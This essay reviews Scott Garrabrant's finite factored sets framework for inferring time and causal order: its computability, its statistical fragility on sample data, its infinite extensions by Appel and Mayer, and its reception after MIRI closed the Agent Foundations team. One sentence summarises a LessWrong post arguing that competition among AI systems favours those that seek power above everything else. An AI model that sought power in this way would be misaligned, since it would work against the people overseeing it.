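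Garrabrant answers that this works only while the graph contains one version of each thing. If it has a node for an agent and another for a coarser description of the same agent, the modeller has to decide which one the outgoing arrows start from. The need for two such nodes is clearest when an agent reasons about predictions of its own reasoning. Garrabrant described that case to Filan but didn't build a factored set for it, so it remains to be shown that his framework handles it better than a graph with an extra node.

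He also admitted to Filan that graphs are still useful. He pictured a graph when he thought about one of his own examples of inferring order, and he found conditional orthogonality harder to visualize than d-separation. He said this seemed like a bad sign, but a weak one because the framework was still new.

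## Whether the method can be computed, used on data and extended to infinite sets

Garrabrant's two examples have four and eight possible outcomes, and he proved the order of their variables by hand. Larger problems would require a program that takes an orthogonality database and works out which claims about order follow from it. In 2021, Garrabrant left open whether any program could do this in every case.

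### A limit on the size of models

A conclusion about order has to hold in infinitely many models, so a program can't check them all. Garrabrant notes that checking them one at a time can only show that an order doesn't follow, by finding a counterexample. Searching through possible proofs can show that an order does follow, but he didn't know whether this could be made efficient.

Most of these models are redundant. With four outcomes there are 15 variables, which form 3,375 triples and 225 ordered pairs. Two models are interchangeable if they agree on which triples are orthogonal and which pairs are in order. There are only finitely many combinations of these properties, and each combination that occurs has a smallest model that produces it. No search needs to go beyond the largest of these smallest models. So a limit on size exists for every sample space, but a program also has to be able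 to calculate it. Garrabrant asked for a limit in terms of the number of outcomes and didn't have one.

The definition of history does provide one, in two steps:

1. Limit the number of factors. List the history of every variable given every event. With four outcomes, 36 of these histories aren't automatically empty. If two factors belong to exactly the same histories on the list, merge them into one factor that records both values. Each history contained both or neither, so merging doesn't change which histories overlap or which contain which. Then drop any factor that belongs to none. Fewer than 2³⁶ factors remain.
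2. Limit the number of values. A set C of factors determines X within E and splits E if the chimera χ_C(s, t) is always in E and in the same part of X as s. If C fails this test, a single pair s and t is enough to show it. Choose one such pair for every failure, keep the factor values that appear in the chosen pairs, and delete the others. Sets that passed still pass, because deleting values only removes cases to check, and sets that failed still fail. With n factors there are at most 36 × 2ⁿ failures, so each factor needs at most 72 × 2ⁿ values.

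The smaller model has the same orthogonalities and the same order as the original, so a program could settle any question about order by checking every model up to this size. The same argument works for any number of outcomes, so inference is decidable, but the size limit is far too large for this search to be practical. Searching even small models takes a lot of computation. Garrabrant's model for three bits has 12 elements, and there are about 69 billion functions from 12 elements to eight outcomes.

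Geiger and Pearl showed that a program can derive independences for causal graphs in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably as variables are added. But their program is given the order of the variables and which earlier ones each depends on, while Garrabrant's has to find the order.

### Counting the tests

Filling in a complete database also takes work. The table shows how that work grows when the outcomes are all the combinations of two, three or four bits.

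| Outcomes | Variables | Triples | Tests on yes-or-no questions | Tests on the recorded bits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 3,375 | 33 | 1 |
| 8 | 4,140 | 71 billion | 44,163 | 6 |
| 16 | 10.5 billion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 19 billion | 24 |

At a billion triples per second, a computer would take 71 seconds to test every triple for eight outcomes and 36 trillion years for 16. The history of a common refinement is the union of the separate histories, so two variables are orthogonal exactly when every yes-or-no question about the first is orthogonal to every yes-or-no question about the second. The computer therefore only has to test pairs of yes-or-no questions within each event, which gives the fourth column. This shortcut assumes that the independences come from some factored set in general position.

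The last column is for Pearl's method, which tests each pair of recorded bits given each set of the others. The numbers in the column before it are higher because Garrabrant's method treats every function as a variable. A proof may need very little of the database (the XOR proof uses two entries), but someone has to know which entries to look for.

### Kehrenberg's examples

Thomas Kehrenberg's *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples* (2022) works through a collider, a chain and a fork by hand. Kehrenberg started from graphs he already understood and turned each into a factored set, without using an orthogonality database. In his collider, the factors are two bits and a six-sided die, so the set has 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 elements. A third bit is 0 if the die shows 6 and is otherwise the XOR of the first two.

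His results agree with d-separation in all three cases. In the fork, neither effect is before the other. In the chain he recovers the whole order, but only because, as he points out, he had built it into the model. The examples therefore test the definitions, not whether anyone can infer an order.

The definition of conditional history is easy to misapply. Kehrenberg reads its second requirement as saying that either the chosen factors or the remaining ones must determine on their own whether an element is in the event, which is too strict. In the collider, the third bit is 1 exactly when the first two bits differ and the die doesn't show 6. Neither the first two bits nor the die alone determines whether the third bit is 1, but the event that it is 1 still splits into a condition on those two bits and a condition on the die. The history of the first bit given this event is therefore just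 the first two bits, whereas Kehrenberg's rule would add the die. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusions about orthogonality.

A program can easily compute a history in a known model with three factors and 24 elements, because there are only eight candidate histories and at most 576 pairs to check for each. Searching for models requires much more computation.

### From probabilities to records

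Garrabrant hopes his framework can be used to infer time "more directly from raw probabilistic data". But his procedure starts from exact probabilities, while a researcher has a limited number of records. Even if two variables are independent, their frequencies in a sample will almost never satisfy the equation for independence exactly, so the researcher has to use a statistical test and treat a pair as independent if there is no clear sign of dependence in the sample.

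The researcher will then mistake weak dependences for independence. Suppose that X is 1 with probability 0.3 and that Y is a copy of X, flipped with probability 0.20 if X is 0 and 0.22 if X is 1. V records whether X and Y differ. X isn't quite independent of V, so the proof that X is before Y doesn't apply. With 1,000 records, a standard test at the 5% level would miss the dependence about nine times in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researcher would need about 16,000 records.

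Garrabrant's procedure treats every entry in the database as certain, so one such mistake can produce an unfounded order or leave the database with no model. Suppose two coins are independent, one fair and the other landing heads 51% of the time. A sample of 1,000 will usually suggest that the fair coin is independent of the other coin and also of their XOR. No factored set allows both independences, as is also the case with two fair coins.

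Mixing makes these errors more likely. Even a small system can produce the apparent independence in cousin_it's "soup". Take 31 independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.1, and let W be the XOR of all of them. Flipping any one bit flips W, so W has all 31 in its history. Yet changing the first bit from 0 to 1 changes the chance that W is 1 by only 0.8³⁰, or about 0.0012, compared with 0.8 if there were only two bits. The researcher would need about 14 million records for an 80% chance of noticing the 0.0012 difference.

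Discovery based on graphs has the same weakness, and general position offers no more protection than faithfulness does. The parameters that violate faithfulness exactly have measure zero, but those that nearly violate it don't, and in a sample of fixed size the two look alike. But discovery based on graphs involves far fewer tests. With three recorded bits it involves six, while considering every function may involve 44,163. If 1,000 of those concern true independences, testing at the 5% level will wrongly reject about 50 of them. A stricter level would reject fewer but mistake more weak dependences for independences. Many of the tests also condition on events that few records satisfy.

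A researcher could reduce the number of tests by choosing in advance which functions to consider, but that brings back the choice of variables that Garrabrant wanted to avoid. Scoring whole models might be more promising. Each factored set model allows a particular family of distributions on the outcomes, so she could fit the factors' probabilities to the data and see how well the model predicts new data. This would tolerate small departures from independence, though it would still require a search through models.

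Whether an outcome is recorded can also depend on the outcome itself, as when someone hears about the two coins only if the bell rings. Garrabrant suggests allowing for this by letting the function f from hidden worlds to outcomes be undefined for some worlds, which the observer never sees. More models then fit the same facts, so fewer conclusions about time order hold in all of them.

Garrabrant's and Kehrenberg's examples of inference are invented, not taken from measurements. David Reber asked on LessWrong in January 2023 whether factored sets could help with causal representation learning, which tries to find causal variables in low-level data such as images. His question is one of 29 posts under the forum's *Finite Factored Sets* tag, and none of their titles mentions a program for inferring order or an analysis of a real dataset. The posts could still contain such work, or it could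 exist elsewhere.

### Infinitely many values

Garrabrant writes that he assumed finiteness "fairly gratuitously" and expects many of his results to hold without it. He wants an infinite version mainly to handle continuous time, where no moment comes immediately before another, so it is unclear what a variable's parents in a causal graph would be. Garrabrant defines "before" by comparing whole histories, which doesn't require parents.

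The easier case has finitely many factors, some with infinitely many values. An example is the plane, with its two real-valued coordinates as factors. Histories still exist, because there are only finitely many sets of factors to intersect, so the definitions of orthogonality and "before" still work. The proof of the fundamental theorem fails because it represents each event as a polynomial with one term per element, and an infinite event would need infinitely many terms. Garrabrant conjectured that the theorem is still true in this case.

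Matthias Mayer, who worked on the 2024 restatement of the framework, has described when someone might want a variable with uncountably many values. If a researcher plots pairs of real numbers and all the points lie almost on the diagonal, she might be confident enough to infer such a variable behind the pattern, even though she has only finitely many points.

### Infinitely many factors

With infinitely many factors, even the definition of history fails. For an endless sequence of coin tosses, with one factor for each toss, let Z be whether the number of heads is finite. Changing any finite number of tosses doesn't change Z. We can therefore leave out any one toss and still determine Z from the others, so no toss belongs to every set of factors that determines Z. The intersection of those sets is empty, but the empty set doesn't determine Z.

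The fundamental theorem also has a problem. Let X be whether every toss lands tails and Y whether every toss lands heads. Both depend on every toss, so Garrabrant thinks they shouldn't count as orthogonal. But when the tosses are independent, all tails can have positive probability only if the chance of heads approaches 0 along the sequence, and all heads only if it approaches 1. At least one of these events therefore has probability zero, so X and Y are independent in every such distribution, although they share every factor.

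Garrabrant considered three ways to define orthogonality here:

- Call two variables orthogonal if two sets of factors with nothing in common determine them. Z is then not orthogonal to itself, because any set that determines it must contain all but finitely many tosses, and two such sets always overlap.
- Keep the old definition, with a variable's history as the intersection of all the sets that determine it. The history of Z is then empty, so Z is orthogonal to itself despite having two possible values.
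- Merge the factors into finitely many groups, treat each group as one factor, and call two variables orthogonal if they are orthogonal for some such grouping.

He was most optimistic about the third, because he conjectured that it alone could satisfy the five axioms in general. The third differs from the first mainly when conditioning on a variable with infinitely many values, since the same grouping then has to work for all of them. But he also saw a possible virtue in the strange result of the second. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, if the tosses are independent, the probability that the number of heads is finite must be 0 or 1. Z is then constant with probability 1, and therefore independent of itself.

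Others soon took up the problem. Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published *Countably Factored Spaces* in September 2021. In July 2023 Mayer posted *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, and that autumn he turned to measurable spaces, which are sets with a specified collection of events that can have probabilities. In three posts on them, he announced a counterexample, then a well-defined history, and then a version of the fundamental theorem.

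Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2025) presents the general result. It replaces the factors with a family of independent random elements, which are random variables whose values need not be numbers. It defines the history of X given Z as a random set of members of this family. The set can vary with the outcome, much as conditional histories in a finite factored set vary with the value of Z. Mayer proves that the histories of X and Y given Z have no member in common, except on a set of outcomes with probability zero, exactly when the independence of the family implies that X and Y are independent given Z.

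Mayer describes the setting as fully general. If the theorem covers the endless coin tosses, it settles both of Garrabrant's awkward cases. Independent tosses make Z independent of itself, so its history can't overlap with itself and must be empty, as it was under Garrabrant's second definition. Independent tosses also make "all tails" and "all heads" independent of each other, so their histories can't overlap. Garrabrant had expected such variables to be non-orthogonal and the theorem to fail. Mayer keeps the theorem by letting history ignore differences of probability zero.

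The drawback is that history in Mayer's theory also depends on which events have probability zero, whereas in the finite theory it depends on the factored set alone. For the coin tosses, one must know something about the coins' biases, since these determine whether "all tails" has probability zero. A theory of continuous time built this way would therefore need some probabilistic information to determine what comes before what.

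## Reception since 2021, and whether the work has stopped

Mayer's general theory first appeared in December 2024, more than three years after Garrabrant published the finite one. In between, Garrabrant almost stopped posting about factored sets, and MIRI closed the team he worked in. The order of these events matters when judging whether the idea failed or the people working on it lost the means to pursue it.

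### The record by date

In May 2021 Garrabrant presented the framework in a talk, *Finite Factored Sets*, at the Topos Institute, a mathematics research centre. He said that, by his personal aesthetics, the subject was about as exciting as MIRI's logical induction. He posted an edited transcript on the forum LessWrong on 23 May. By the end of August he had also posted the definitions and proofs in six parts, given a second talk for LessWrong readers and recorded the interview with Filan. During the second talk, Ramana Kumar said he was formalising the results in HOL, a system for checking proofs by computer, as he had already done for Cartesian frames.

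The formal paper followed in September. According to MIRI's *September 2021 Newsletter* (2021), it is essentially identical to the six posts, so it added little beyond a citable form of the theory. That same month, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, published an introduction, and Alex Appel published an extension to countably many factors.

In 2022 most of the new writing was explanatory. Chris van Merwijk asked in March what the equivalent of Pearl's intervention operator would be, and Kehrenberg posted his worked examples two days later. Garrabrant published his post on counterfactability in November. In December Magdalena Wache posted *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, which teaches the theory through diagrams and exercises. Mayer's four posts on reformulating and generalising the theory appeared between July and November 2023, and J Bostock wrote two on causal graphs early in 2024.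 In December 2024, Garrabrant, Wache, Mayer and three others released the paper on factored space models, and Mayer released his own paper.

LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* tag had collected 29 posts by late July 2026. Sorted by year and author, they show when Garrabrant stopped and who continued:

| Year | Posts | By Garrabrant | By Mayer | By others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
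| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2023 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2024 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026, to late July | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Garrabrant wrote one of the nine posts from 2021 with Rob Bensinger, and another only announces the formal paper and its companion on Cartesian frames. Mayer's July 2025 post also announces a paper that was already public.

The newest post under the tag is "Pythia", which an author writing as plex published in November 2025 to argue that competition among AI systems favours those that seek power above everything else. It quotes Garrabrant's line that "agency is time travel" and mentions factored sets once, in a footnote, for the idea that an abstract algorithm comes before the physical systems that run it. The post shows that Garrabrant's informal picture of agency still had readers in late 2025, but it shouldn't count as work on the theory because it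 doesn't use the framework's factorizations or histories.

### Admired more than used

LessWrong's moderators recommended the talk to the whole forum soon after it appeared. The writer of their notice called the framework fascinating, welcomed the discovery of a simple new integer sequence, and said that, to the best of the writer's understanding, the framework "makes substantive improvements on the Pearlian paradigm". At the end of 2022, 238 forum members voted on the best posts of 2021. The talk came 24th of 149 posts, and *Saving Time*, the informal essay on agency, came 59th, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*.

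Shah gave the theory its widest introduction in his Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research. He started from one view of deep learning, that it matters because neural networks learn which features of their data are important, where people once had to design those features by hand. On this view, Garrabrant's complaint about Pearl is that causal inference still depends on features somebody has picked in advance. Shah warned that he had taken more liberty than usual in interpreting the results. Before publishing, he posted a draft under the talk and asked for someone to check the section on orthogonality.

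That request came from a person who regularly summarised technical papers, and other readers had the same trouble. At the second talk, Filan asked whether the theory had pictures, because he had liked being able to see causality in them. Wache supplied them in a post eighteen months later. It has the highest score under the tag, with 189 points against 157 for the talk itself, while the six posts containing the definitions and proofs scored between 21 and 36 each. Those six posts drew 21 comments in total, compared with 97 for the talk. These figures suggest that many people liked the idea but few worked through the proofs, although forum scores measure enthusiasm and accessibility more than merit.

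A reader who later reviewed the talk had thought about factored sets "in the past year or two" but kept returning to Pearl's diagrams and was "not really sure why". The reviewer attributed this partly to taste, because the talk opens with combinatorics, a branch of mathematics they particularly disliked. Garrabrant, who had pictured a graph for one of his own examples, replied by recommending a post on translating between factored sets and graphs.

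I don't think a dislike of combinatorics is the whole explanation. A reader who learns d-separation can apply it the same day to a five-node diagram, and software can already find such diagrams from data. To use conditional orthogonality, the same reader still has to invent a factored set for each problem and work out its histories by hand. Until software can do this, a sympathetic reader has good reason to go back to graphs.

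### Who cites it

The framework has had much less response in academia than on LessWrong. The clearest citations of the 2021 paper are in the two papers of December 2024, both by Garrabrant, Mayer and their collaborators. These show that the group kept building on the theory, but not that other causality researchers have adopted it. Both papers discuss the academic literature on causal graphs at length, but a citation from a researcher in causal discovery or causal abstraction with no tie to the group would be stronger evidence of academic uptake.

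The work has nevertheless gained closer ties to universities. Garrabrant's colleagues include Leon Lang of the University of Amsterdam and Holger Dell of Goethe University Frankfurt and the IT University of Copenhagen. Mayer submitted a version of *A Theory of Structural Independence* as his master's thesis at the University of Bonn. His bibliography lists the six-author paper as submitted to the *Journal of Causal Inference*, a specialist journal whose referees would be well placed to judge its claims against Pearl, but submission does not mean the journal accepted it.

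Two of the theory's three main authors came from its small readership. Wache and Mayer first wrote publicly about the theory to explain or reformulate it, and the 2024 paper credits them and Garrabrant with equal contributions.

### MIRI closes the team

Garrabrant developed factored sets as part of MIRI's work on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. MIRI said in its April 2024 newsletter that it would continue to support some technical research, but that its new top priority was "broad public communication and policy change". Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful about international agreements to halt the development of frontier AI.

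Two months later, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI capabilities advanced, they grew increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI's leadership considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's financial sponsorship, before deciding to part ways. In the announcement, MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" without singling out factored sets for praise or blame.

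Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, described the same event more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), writing that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of a job for a little over a month. Discussions about the decision, then grant applications and job searches, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had no funding yet and asked readers for monthly donations.

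Some people thought the separation might help. Under MIRI's announcement, a commenter said they had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. They reasoned that a separate organisation could raise money and set its own agenda, instead of depending on leaders who had little hope for the work. The commenter was trying to arrange financial sponsorship, but said the team hadn't yet agreed on a leadership structure or a research agenda. Another commenter asked how Garrabrant and Demski would support themselves.

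Garrabrant co-wrote the factored space paper, which appeared five months later. Four of its six authors, including him, still give MIRI as an affiliation, probably because they did much of the work there. He lists a personal contact address instead of the MIRI one he used in 2021. Paul Christiano, who was never one of the theory's developers but whose comments did much to explain it to other readers, had by then become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

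### Abandoned, or left without a home

There is a reasonable case that Garrabrant dropped the idea because it didn't deliver. He cared most about agents, and the promised writing on embedded agency amounts to one post from November 2022. When a commenter, alkjash, asked in May 2021 for open combinatorial problems, Garrabrant named the limit on model size, the infinite version of the fundamental theorem, an efficient program for inferring order, and axioms that describe exactly which complete sets of orthogonality facts have a model. Mayer has since dealt with the infinite version of the theorem, but no post under the tag presents the program, which mattered most for anyone hoping to use the method.

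The timing also suggests that MIRI wasn't the only cause of the slowdown. Garrabrant stopped posting regularly in September 2021, almost three years before he lost his job on the team in 2024, so losing it can't explain why he published so little about agents in 2022 and 2023. A likelier reason is that the problem was harder than he had hoped, since he was already unsure in 2021 how to define an agent.

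However, none of the people involved has described the framework as a failure, and their later papers do not suggest that they have abandoned it. In 2024, Garrabrant and colleagues restated the central claims in a more general form and said they were interested in applying such ideas to the inner workings of neural networks. Mayer is confident that further work will lead to better statistical methods for finding causes, and he devotes a section to directions for that work. MIRI's decision was a judgement about a whole type of research and the time available for it. A staff member wrote under the announcement that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the writer considered its existence a net benefit. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee speaking personally called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of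 its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

The evidence therefore favours different explanations for different parts of the work. The application to agents stalled by the end of 2022, for reasons that had little to do with MIRI's change of strategy. Work on the mathematics continued for at least two more years, with Mayer and Wache doing a larger share of it, and the most general results came after the team had left MIRI. The loss of salaries and a shared workplace explains the quiet since then better than a loss of belief in the theory does, but this is an inference from the timing and from Demski's account of his own situation.

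It is also too early to call the mathematics dormant. By late July 2026, the last technical post under the tag was a year old, but both of the December 2024 papers came out during an earlier 17-month gap between posts, from February 2024 to July 2025.
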